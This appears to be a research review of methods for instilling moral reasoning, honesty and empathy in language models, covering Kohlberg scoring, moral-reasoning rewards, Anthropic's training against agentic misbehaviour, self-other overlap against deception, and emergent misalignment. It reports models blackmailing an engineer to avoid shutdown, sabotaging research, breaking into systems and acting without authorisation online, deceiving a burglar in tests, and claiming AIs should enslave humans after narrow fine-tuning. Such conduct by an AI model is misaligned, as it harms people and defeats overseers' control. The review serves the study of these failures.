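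The human figures are rough because Kasat and colleagues take them partly from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save and didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. The paper's figures for the models are also not fully consistent. One breakdown shows stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would make stage 4 less than 2% of all responses instead of 10%. But on any of these figures, the models' responses cluster near the top of Kohlberg's stages.

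Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral ventriloquism" to suggest that models have learned what mature moral reasoning sounds like, because the people and models who score outputs during training prefer answers that appeal to rights and universal principles. They acknowledge that the argument may be circular, because this training rewards much the same language that Kohlberg's top stages describe, and the models used as judges went through similar training.

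As a partial control, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which should have had less moral training. It used a sparser moral vocabulary. They also say that it reached lower stages, but its average of 5.33 was higher than six of the other models' and equal to DeepSeek R1's. Less moral training may therefore change a model's vocabulary without changing its stage.

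### Whether the reasons matched the choices

The researchers also compared the stage of a model's reasoning with the action it chose. Overall, the two were fairly strongly associated, with a score of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for actions the researchers classed as lower-stage. This gap between reasoning and action was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, which both had extra training in reasoning.

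Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch a logical inconsistency, which is too strong. In part of their analysis, they treat breaking a rule as the principled choice, expected of a stage 5 or 6 reasoner. But Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons behind a choice, and a person can follow a rule for a high-stage reason. A doctor does this when she tells a patient the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own care. The models followed the rule almost every time in the doctor dilemma and broke it almost every time in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas. This pattern may be sensible.

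A better test would check whether the reasons in a response support its choice. Researchers could remove the choice and see whether a reader can guess it from the reasons. They could also edit the reasons and see whether the choice changes, as in the experiment that replaced the moral foundations a model had named.

The researchers have better evidence for their claim that the models' stages hardly varied between dilemmas. They conclude from this that the responses were "logically indistinguishable", but two responses can both appeal to universal principles and otherwise have little in common. Kohlberg expected a person's stage to be much the same across problems, although Kasat and colleagues cite later studies in which people varied more than the models did.

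### A developmental scale without a childhood

A child reaches a stage of moral reasoning after passing through earlier ones. A girl who says that cheating is unfair may have said two years earlier that cheaters get caught, and the change is evidence that her thinking has developed. A language model learns from examples of every stage at once, because its pretraining text includes children's stories, court judgments and philosophy papers. There's no particular reason to expect it to learn about obedience first and universal rights last.

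Kasat and colleagues treat size as a rough substitute for age. They argue that if models really developed moral reasoning, their stages would rise with scale and settle around stage 4, as in human adults. But a model with 235 billion parameters didn't develop from one with eight billion. Scoring the same model at intervals during its training would be a better test of development. Even then, the absence of stages would show only that the model had learned in a different order from a child, and it could still reason correctly.

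So researchers can't infer from a high score that a model has matured, or from an unusual pattern of scores that its reasoning is fake. A high stage describes the model's text, which tends to defend choices by appealing to principles instead of laws or other people's approval. Kasat and colleagues accept that finding out whether anything deeper lies behind the text would take evidence from inside the network.

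Describing responses by their stage on Kohlberg's scale could still be useful, but the scale would make a poor reward for training. Most responses already score near the top, which leaves little room for improvement. The order of the stages is also a moral position, and psychologists dispute the theory behind it. Someone who thinks that loyalty to family or respect for law should sometimes override abstract principle has no reason to want a model trained to score higher on the scale.

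### Paying for moral reasoning

A developer can reward moral reasoning without assuming that it develops in stages. Singh (2026) did this in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The models played against tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

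Singh trained three models in three ways. One version of each received only the payoffs from the game. The second also received a reward for moral actions, a method from earlier work by Tennant and others. The third received a reward for moral reasoning instead:

action version: reward = game payoff + 0.5 × action score

reasoning version: reward = game payoff + 0.5 × reasoning score

Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reasoning score, marking what the model wrote from 0 to 4 on four dimensions:

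- **Framework alignment:** whether the reasoning is consistent with deontology, the view that morality is a matter of duties and not just of consequences.
- **Reasoning quality:** how good the argument is.
- **Action coherence:** whether the reasoning supports the action.
- **Gamification penalty:** presumably a deduction for treating a moral choice as a game to win.

The third dimension covers the mismatch Kasat and colleagues were looking for. A model would lose marks if it wrote about its duty not to betray the other player and then defected. The experiment shows whether rewarding reasons works better than rewarding actions, but it doesn't test a theory of how people think, because deontology comes from moral philosophy.

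Singh tested the models on 200 questions about common-sense morality and duties from a benchmark called ETHICS, and on 30 stories with four possible actions each. Raters had marked every action from 0 to 1 for problems such as harm, deception and selfishness, so a lower score is better. These are the results without any adversarial prompts:

| Training | Gemma 27B: questions | Gemma 27B: stories | Gemma 9B: questions | Gemma 9B: stories | Llama 8B: questions | Llama 8B: stories |
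|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 | 81.0% | 0.050 | 62.5% | 0.086 |
| Payoffs alone | 77.5% | 0.046 | 81.0% | 0.083 | 63.5% | 0.069 |
| Payoffs and moral actions | 66.5% | 0.035 | 83.0% | 0.072 | 63.0% | 0.065 |
| Payoffs and moral reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 83.5% | 0.067 | 62.5% | 0.072 |

Rewarding reasoning had almost the same effect as rewarding actions. With the largest model, both rewards lowered accuracy on the questions by 11.5 points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Singh checked that the model was still giving readable answers, so its moral judgments had changed. Both rewards slightly improved its behaviour in the stories, but the untrained model already behaved well there, and 30 stories are too few to establish such a small gain.

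Singh writes that the models trained on reasoning behaved most ethically in all cases, but the table shows this only for the largest model. The untrained 9B model did better in the stories than any trained version, and Llama did best when rewarded for actions. Moral rewards also made the largest model's ethical behaviour more robust under pressure, though not completely robust.

Nobody checked Claude's reasoning scores against people's moral judgments, a weakness also seen in the work on empathy. Singh warns that a model could learn Claude's moral leanings, or a style Claude scores highly, without acting any better. For a much smaller model with two billion parameters, the scores hardly varied between attempts, so good and bad reasoning earned almost the same reward, which can't steer behaviour. Singh suspects that small models trained this way learn moral language instead of moral behaviour.

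### Showing a model what to do, and showing it why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons with actions in a different way. A year earlier, Anthropic had published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents, using tools such as email on their own. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did terrible things, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out.

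They mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

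Researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios resembling the tests. In each example, the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
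| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows make an unusually clean comparison because the assistant behaves well in both sets of examples. For the third row, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully. Results were similar when every set had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

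Still, the best version of the extra instruction required the model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, as well as to give reasons. The training may therefore have passed on these values along with the habit of explaining them. Training on equally long explanations that appeal only to, say, the risk of getting caught would separate the two effects. In Kohlberg's terms, this would replace stage 5 reasons with stage 1 reasons.

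### Giving advice instead of facing temptation

The result in the last row of the table is more surprising because the training examples look nothing like the tests. In those examples, the user faces the dilemma, and Claude has no tools and nothing at stake.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks Claude about a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers are now exploiting the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because the choice needs people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, then suggests letting software take small, reversible steps immediately while people still approve anything that could seriously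 disrupt supply.

The conversations cover principles from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. For each principle, Claude wrote a dilemma, improved the wording, drafted a reply, and then rewrote the reply after being given the relevant part of the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues tested these steps by leaving them out. Without the improvement to the dilemmas, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than no training. The replies therefore had to be good by the constitution's standards, not merely discuss ethical dilemmas. The experiment can't show whether the better advice or the better explanations mattered more.

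The advice needed about 1/28 as much text as the test-like cases to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. The paper's introduction says the advice reduced misbehaviour to zero, but the more detailed results imply a rate of about 1%.

### Documents and stories

Anthropic also taught models its constitution through documents. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution or showed an AI acting on it. The researchers trained models on these, then on ordinary chat. When they turned the same documents into questions and answers, the models learned the content less well. The researchers suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat example may teach only that the assistant makes things up about itself.

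The fictional stories portray an AI that behaves admirably. Many show a difficult conversation with a user, and they aren't about blackmail. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The final rate was lower with the advice, but the two results come from different tests and starting models, so we can't use them to rank the methods.

In one group of stories that borrowed from psychology, about 12,000 showed an AI with good "mental health" that set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm when a conversation got difficult. The narration described the AI's thoughts and feelings. The reasoning was that a model learns what characters are like from writing about people, so a character with healthy habits should behave well in other ways too.

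Adding these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. A matched control would use the same number of stories about an equally decent AI, without describing its inner life or showing it using psychological skills.

### What carried over to separate audits

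A model that had learned only not to blackmail people would still score low on the blackmail test. Anthropic therefore ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour and that the training didn't target.

Training on test-like cases nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests but did not reduce it in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training worse than useless in one respect, because it makes the problem harder to detect without solving it. The model trained on the advice had the best overall audit result of those compared. Training on the constitution documents and then on good chat examples also improved audit scores, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

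Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, but reasons can't be the whole explanation for what carried over. The largest set of test-like cases already included ethical reasoning, and it didn't help in the audit. The advice covered many different situations, and that variety may have mattered as much as the reasons.

Another of their experiments supports this. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises in reinforcement learning. The tools weren't useful for the task and had nothing to do with ethics, but scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster.

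Released models show the same pattern, though they differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training.

### Moral education without a theory

This training looks a lot like bringing up a child. Parents and teachers also discuss dilemmas, explain what a community stands for, and tell stories about admirable characters. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, interprets the constitution as an attempt to build a person, citing its repeated appeals to what "a good person" would do.

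But *Teaching Claude Why* tests no named psychological theory. The advice doesn't progress through Kohlberg's stages, and none of the training sets follows Rest's components, Haidt's account of intuition or the moral foundations, so its success isn't evidence for any of these theories. The paper shows that certain kinds of text improved Claude's behaviour, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why.

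In some ways this makes the evidence easier to interpret than much of the evidence for theory-grounded systems. Whether a model blackmails someone can be judged without relying on any theory, and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios. The comparison between examples with and without ethical reasoning also holds the behaviour constant, which an ordinary ablation wouldn't. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training data and the audit, and that the experiments mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models.

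### "Often generalizes poorly"

Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts can both be true. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and found one method that failed to carry over and a few that succeeded, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* also come from the older Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whereas Lindsey was writing about a period when models had become much more capable.

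Events in between support the more pessimistic view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames its own lax security. But it also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is close to what the blackmail tests measure. The incidents show that the newer training was insufficient, but it may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

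Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. This is a difficulty for any method that rewards or checks written moral reasoning, as Singh's does, because a model's written reasons may have less to do with its decisions when it needs to write less to reach them.

Training can generalize when researchers know exactly which failure they are trying to fix. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training methods for ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving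 the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the results.

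## A training objective taken from the neuroscience of empathy

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) describe a method, developed at the company AE Studio, that they hoped would make models less deceptive. They trained models to process a sentence about themselves and a matching sentence about someone else in a similar way, an idea they took from brain research on empathy. The method uses no examples of good behaviour, whereas Anthropic trained Claude on text that showed good advice, ethical reasoning or admirable behaviour.

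### Your own pain and someone else's

For many years, most neuroscientists agreed that seeing someone in pain activates some of the same brain regions as being in pain, mainly the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. This overlap suggested that people understand others' pain partly through the same brain processes that underlie their own.

Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* why that consensus has weakened. The shared activity may reflect general arousal or unpleasantness instead of pain. Many studies also looked only at whether a whole region was active, so they couldn't distinguish one group of neurons that responds to both kinds of pain from two neighbouring groups that each respond to one. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016) examined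 finer patterns of activity. One pattern predicted how intense people's own pain was and another predicted how much pain they thought others were in, but neither predicted both.

People may differ in how similarly their brains respond to their own pain and to someone else's. About a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone hurt. Li and colleagues scanned the brains of about 65 students who received electric shocks and saw cues falsely indicating that an experimenter was receiving them too. A computer program had more trouble using the scans to tell the student's shocks from the experimenter's supposed shocks when the student was someone who said they feel others' pain.

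Some evidence also links overlap to altruism. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 28 who hadn't. The donors' brain responses to their own pain and a stranger's were more alike. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, this difference disappeared for pain, but a difference remained for the fear of coming pain.

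These results are correlations. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026) describes better evidence, from experiments in which a placebo dulled people's own pain and reduced their empathy for others' pain. But increasing the overlap on purpose may be difficult. In *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026), meditation training had no detectable effect on people's brain responses to a stranger's pain.

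The link between overlap and honesty is much weaker. Carauleanu and colleagues infer it from separate findings that altruists lie less when a lie would hurt someone, and that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap and are more likely to deceive. The kidney donor study didn't measure honesty. On AE Studio's website, Carauleanu and colleagues call the link "a principled basis" for their method, but on this evidence it is a reasonable guess at best.

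### Shrinking the distance between two prompts

The training uses pairs of unfinished prompts. In one pair, the first prompt tells the model that it wants to steal an item, then breaks off after "If you needed to suggest one room to yourself". The second has the same wording, except that Bob wants to steal the item and the model would suggest the room to him. The researchers filled three such templates with many different items.

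As a network reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these at one chosen layer for both prompts in a pair and calculated the mean squared difference:

overlap loss = (1/n) × sum of (self activation − other activation)²

Suppose there are only three activations. The prompt about the model gives 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5, and the prompt about Bob gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.6, −0.6 and 0, so the loss is (0.36 + 0.36 + 0)/3 = 0.24. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the activations become 0.6, 0.0 and 0.5 for the model and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 for Bob, it falls to about 0.03.

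The formula does not refer to lying, and the model never sees a correct answer, so if the method works, it can't be because the model copied honest replies. The method also takes little compute. Fine-tuning three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Bob the burglar

In the test scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room has something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another has something expensive, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which is where. The prompt tells the model that it wants to steal the expensive item and stop others from stealing it. Bob asks where the expensive item is, and the model must recommend a room. Sending him to the cheap item counts as deception, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

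The researchers tested three open models, now outdated, with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters. They trained each model with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and tested every version on 250 examples with new rooms and items. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, a general test marked out of 10.

| Model | Deceptive: original | Deceptive: asked to be honest | Deceptive: after training | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: after training |
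|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The drops are far too large to be due to chance, and general ability fell only slightly. Gemma's results varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 7 points. In the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the rate before training evidently depends on the details of the test.

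The researchers also varied the scenario by changing Bob's name to Oliver, "steal" to "want", and "recommend" to "mention", in every combination. They added two scenarios less similar to the training prompts: a treasure hunt, and an escape room where the model and Bob both need a key.

| Model | Seven small variations (average) | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% → 12.4% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
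| Gemma 2 27B | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 0.8% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

For the two larger models, the effect clearly extends beyond the exact wording of the training prompts, but Mistral, the smaller model, hardly changed in the treasure hunt. The difference may be due to size, but the researchers also trained the larger models with a learning rate nine times higher, which makes each training step bigger.

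In all these scenarios, someone still wants a valuable thing and the model must choose between two rooms. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are simplified and call for tests on more realistic tasks, including ones where a model hides its intentions over a long period. Such tests matter because, as with Anthropic's training against blackmail, an improvement on cases similar to the training examples may not carry over to different ones.

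### What else could make the model name the right room

The only alternative the researchers tried was adding "Please be honest to Bob" to the prompt. That isn't a matched control, because the overlap method trains the network for many steps, while the added prompt leaves it unchanged.

A fairer comparison would fine-tune the same models on an equal number of ordinary honest answers. This would probably also work well on the burglar test, so it would be more useful to test which method carries over better to other situations. Ordinary training can reduce deception without a theory of empathy. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reduce deception by 77.6% in conversations about housing, but the tasks and models differ too much to compare that figure with the drops above.

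Another control would apply the same loss to unrelated pairs, such as a sentence about Bob and a sentence about the weather. This would test whether training on any pair of prompts lowers the deception rate by making the model worse at deceiving. To deceive Bob, the model has to work out where the item is, apply the goal of keeping him away, and then name the other room. If the training disrupted that last step, the model would name the room with the item and appear honest. Random choice would not explain the 2.7% deception rate, because a model choosing at random should deceive Bob half the time.

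The choice of prompts also allows a more specific explanation. A thief who recommends a room to himself will pick the one with the valuable item, so making the prompt about Bob resemble the prompt about the model pushes the model towards recommending that room to Bob. It could learn this without becoming more honest, since the honest answer in every deception test is the room with the valuable item. Researchers could check by having Bob ask for the plastic fork. An honest model would send him to the fork, while a model that had learned to name the room with the valuable item would send him to the espresso machine.

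The trained Mistral's explanations fit this account better than they fit empathy. In one published example, the model correctly sends Bob to the dining room but makes up the claim that the fork in the bedroom "is a decoy to mislead others". It shows no concern for Bob. Two published examples can't establish how common such explanations are, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose the room.

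Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or either of the training controls, so the evidence supports the claim that the method affects results on this test, but not the theory behind the method.

### Whether the model still knows who is who

A model could reduce the loss to zero by treating itself and Bob as the same. The researchers tested for this with a scenario called Perspectives, in which the model finds an object in one room and Bob finds the same kind of object in another. When asked where Bob thinks the object is, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, both before and after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%. The models therefore still distinguished themselves from Bob at least partly, though the test is easy because the prompt says which room Bob explored.

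Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this. Across the layers the researchers measured, the average distance between the two kinds of prompt fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys, so a large difference remained. In Gemma, the distance didn't change, but the researchers then measured a different part of the network, the attention layers, and found a 30% drop. This is weaker evidence, because choosing a new measure after finding no effect on the first makes a positive result easier to find. The researchers don't report whether the training runs with the most overlap also had the least deception, which they could have checked.

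It is also unclear how much the distance has to do with a representation of the self. The paired prompts differ in grammar as well as meaning, since one addresses the model as "you" and the other names a third person. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that models represent harm to themselves and a user's suffering differently, but it faced a similar problem because the harm scenarios all said "you" and the others were in the first person. The researchers therefore tested harmless sentences that also addressed the model, such as praise. These scored −0.03 on the internal measure of pain, compared with 0.43 for harm to the model, so the word "you" alone didn't produce the response to harm. The overlap experiments need a similar check.

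### An agent that ignores its neighbour

A second experiment used two simple agents that move around a flat space. Only the blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the goal, so the red agent follows it. The researchers rewarded blue for luring red to the wrong landmark, and blue learned to go there before heading to the real goal.

They then added the overlap loss, and Blue's behaviour became close to that of an agent trained without any incentive to deceive. This result is impressive in one respect, because the reward for deception was still in place.

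But "self" and "other" have different meanings here. The "self" activations come from moments when red is out of sight, and the "other" activations come from the same moments with red placed in view. Making them similar teaches blue to respond less to red's presence. An agent that ignores red can't deceive or help it, and will go straight to the goal as the honest agent does.

The researchers could also use overlap to identify which of two agents was deceptive, with 94% accuracy after a few hundred episodes and 100% after more. The same explanation applies, because a deceptive agent has to track its victim, so its activity should change when the victim appears. Overlap could therefore be a useful warning sign in simple settings, but this result has little to do with empathy.

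### From overlap to caring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that overlap doesn't produce concern for others even in a brain, and he names Carauleanu's earlier claims as one of his targets. In his example, thinking about eating tofu yourself and thinking about a friend eating it both involve the idea of tofu, so the brain activity overlaps. But only eating it yourself fills you up, so a brain that learns from rewards will soon attach a good feeling to the first thought and nothing to the second, just as people can like tofu and dislike feta although the two look similar.

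On this view, any concern that arises from overlap is a mistake that learning will correct unless a special mechanism protects it. Byrnes allows that evolution may have provided one. In the AE Studio experiments, the overlap loss protects the concern, so the objection doesn't rule out the results. But it does predict problems once the loss is removed. Researchers could test this by continuing to train the blue agent with the reward for deception but without the overlap loss, and checking whether the luring returns.

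Greater overlap could also do harm. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* reviews research in which people who identified too closely with someone who was suffering became upset themselves and withdrew instead of helping. An assistant also has a more basic need to distinguish between people. For example, if it orders lunch for someone with a nut allergy, it must remember which person has the allergy.

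Carauleanu and colleagues recognise this danger. They directly changed the activations of only one layer and used prompts about a specific task. They also propose adding a term to the loss to preserve a language model's other abilities, as they did for the blue agent. But they also suggest increasing the overlap between a model's own preferences and its user's, which the model would most need to tell apart.

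### A formal account of artificial empathy

In *Artificial Empathy* (August 2026), Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan described the overlap method as "primarily intuition-driven" and noted that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which others. They based their alternative on simulation theory, the view that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place.

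They define the task as finding the agents in an environment and working out what each one is trying to do, just by watching. Their system starts as a copy of an agent that has already learned a different game. It assumes that whatever it is watching perceives the world, expects actions to have effects and values some outcomes more than others, much as it does. It then adjusts these assumptions to predict what happens next:

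total loss = prediction error + 10 × indecision + 100 × change in perception + 1,000 × change in expected effects + 1,000 × change in values

The indecision term makes the system settle on one prediction of the next action. The last three terms penalise it for becoming too different from the agent it started as. Something that moves with a purpose should be easier to predict in this way than something that moves at random.

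Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid, starting with an agent that had learned to collect food. The system then watched another agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random. Over five runs, the system learned to imitate the purposeful agent and performed almost as well as that agent, despite the decoy.

This account is more precise than the overlap method about what the system should compute, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The grid was small and fully visible, and the starting agent was built like the one it watched. The reported results compare the system with a random walk and with the agent it imitated, but not with a copy that started from random settings, so they can't show that the system benefited from using itself as a model.

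The system also only predicts. The paper leaves for future work the step that would make the system act for someone else's benefit, which is combining another agent's goals with its own. Working out what people want doesn't require caring about them, since con artists are good at it too. Byrnes makes much the same point when he distinguishes simulating someone's feelings from caring about them.

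## Cognitive therapy's model of belief as a forecast of what training spreads

In the earlier cases, developers used a psychological theory to design things such as a template, a reward or a training objective. They can also use a theory to forecast the effects of training. For example, before training a companion chatbot on a shy, self-deprecating character's lines, they could ask what else tends to accompany that way of talking, and then test the trained model for it.

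### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers need forecasts because training often changes more than they intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and advice that was dangerous or illegal.

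After training, 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of only 6% on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

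Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent the answers seem to show. The finding surprised researchers in the field, and Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict such effects. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), developers usually discover side effects only after training, and often after release.

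### Beck's model

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s. He had first looked for hidden anger in depressed patients' dreams, because psychoanalysts thought that anger turned inward caused depression. *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (Beck, Rush and colleagues, 2024) recounts that he instead found the same themes of loss and defeat that his patients talked about when awake. He concluded that their negative beliefs about themselves were central to their depression.

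In Beck's model, core beliefs are sweeping ideas such as "I am unlovable". They shape a person's rules for living, which therapists call intermediate beliefs, and their automatic thoughts, which are immediate interpretations of events. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man who thinks "she doesn't care about me" when a friend doesn't answer his greeting. This thought may come from a rule that friends stop caring about people who let them down, which may in turn come from a belief that he is unlovable. Someone who assumed that the friend was in a hurry would have no reason to be upset.

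Core beliefs also affect what people do, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events. Beck and colleagues describe a man who wants a job but believes he is incompetent, so he doesn't apply for any. He then takes his unemployment as proof that he is incompetent.

*A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* questions whether anyone has ever held an intermediate belief, one of the levels in cognitive therapy's model. The model is still useful for forecasting because it connects one kind of remark to many kinds of behaviour.

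### One late bus, six beliefs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested in October 2026 whether these connections also appear in language models. They used three pairs of opposite beliefs. Suppose a bus is late and someone is going to miss the start of a friend's birthday dinner. These invented thoughts show how each belief might affect their reaction:

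| Belief | Immediate thought (invented) |
|---|---|
| Worthless | "It makes no difference whether I turn up." |
| Worthy | "My evening matters too. They should run on time." |
| Unlovable | "They'll have more fun without me." |
| Lovable | "They'll save me a seat." |
| Incapable | "I can't even get across town properly." |
| Capable | "I'll work out another way to get there." |

Suppose researchers train a model on hundreds of "incapable" thoughts like this one, then ask it why a colleague got a project it had applied for. If the model has learned only the thoughts' wording, its explanations should not shift in any particular direction. If it has learned to be negative, it should favour every gloomy explanation, including "nobody there likes me". If it has acquired something like the belief that it is incapable, it should particularly favour "I would have made a mess of it".

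Wu and colleagues trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on one of six beliefs at a time. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies to everyday situations. The situations and questions were the same for every belief, and the questions, such as "What went through your mind?", asked only for an immediate reaction. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

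For the test, clinicians wrote 96 other situations, each with a question and six possible replies, one per belief. The model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Nine clinically trained raters who hadn't seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

The main results are for the five levels that the training questions didn't cover. The table shows how much more often models chose the trained belief after training.

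| What the question asked about | Increase, lowest to highest model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| General statements about oneself, and rules for living | 19 to 32 |
| Coping | 8 to 22 |
| Attention and memory | 8 to 21 |
| Explanations of events | 10 to 24 |

The average increase across the five levels was between 14 and 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Every model shifted at every level, which is strong evidence that training on immediate reactions affects much more than those reactions. But the models still chose the trained belief only 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%.

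### Ruling out simpler explanations

To check whether fine-tuning on any replies to these situations might have caused the shift, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies. This raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, so fine-tuning alone can have a large effect on one belief. But it can't explain the average shift. A model makes one choice per question, so any gain for one belief is a loss for the others, and the changes from neutral training add up to zero across the six beliefs. In every comparison, training on a belief also raised that belief more than neutral training did.

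Similar wording in the training text and the test explains part of the shift, although none of the test replies appeared word for word in the training text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the third of test cases most similar to the training text shifted by 39 points, and the least similar third shifted by 15. But across six models, removing the most similar situations and replies from the test changed the average shift by at most about two points.

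General positivity or negativity also explains part of the change in models' choices. The researchers tried to predict how choices would change in a model they had left out of the calculation. Whether a reply was positive or negative accounted for 30% of the variation. Adding the trained belief raised this to 40%, and noise in the data probably limits any prediction to about two thirds of the variation.

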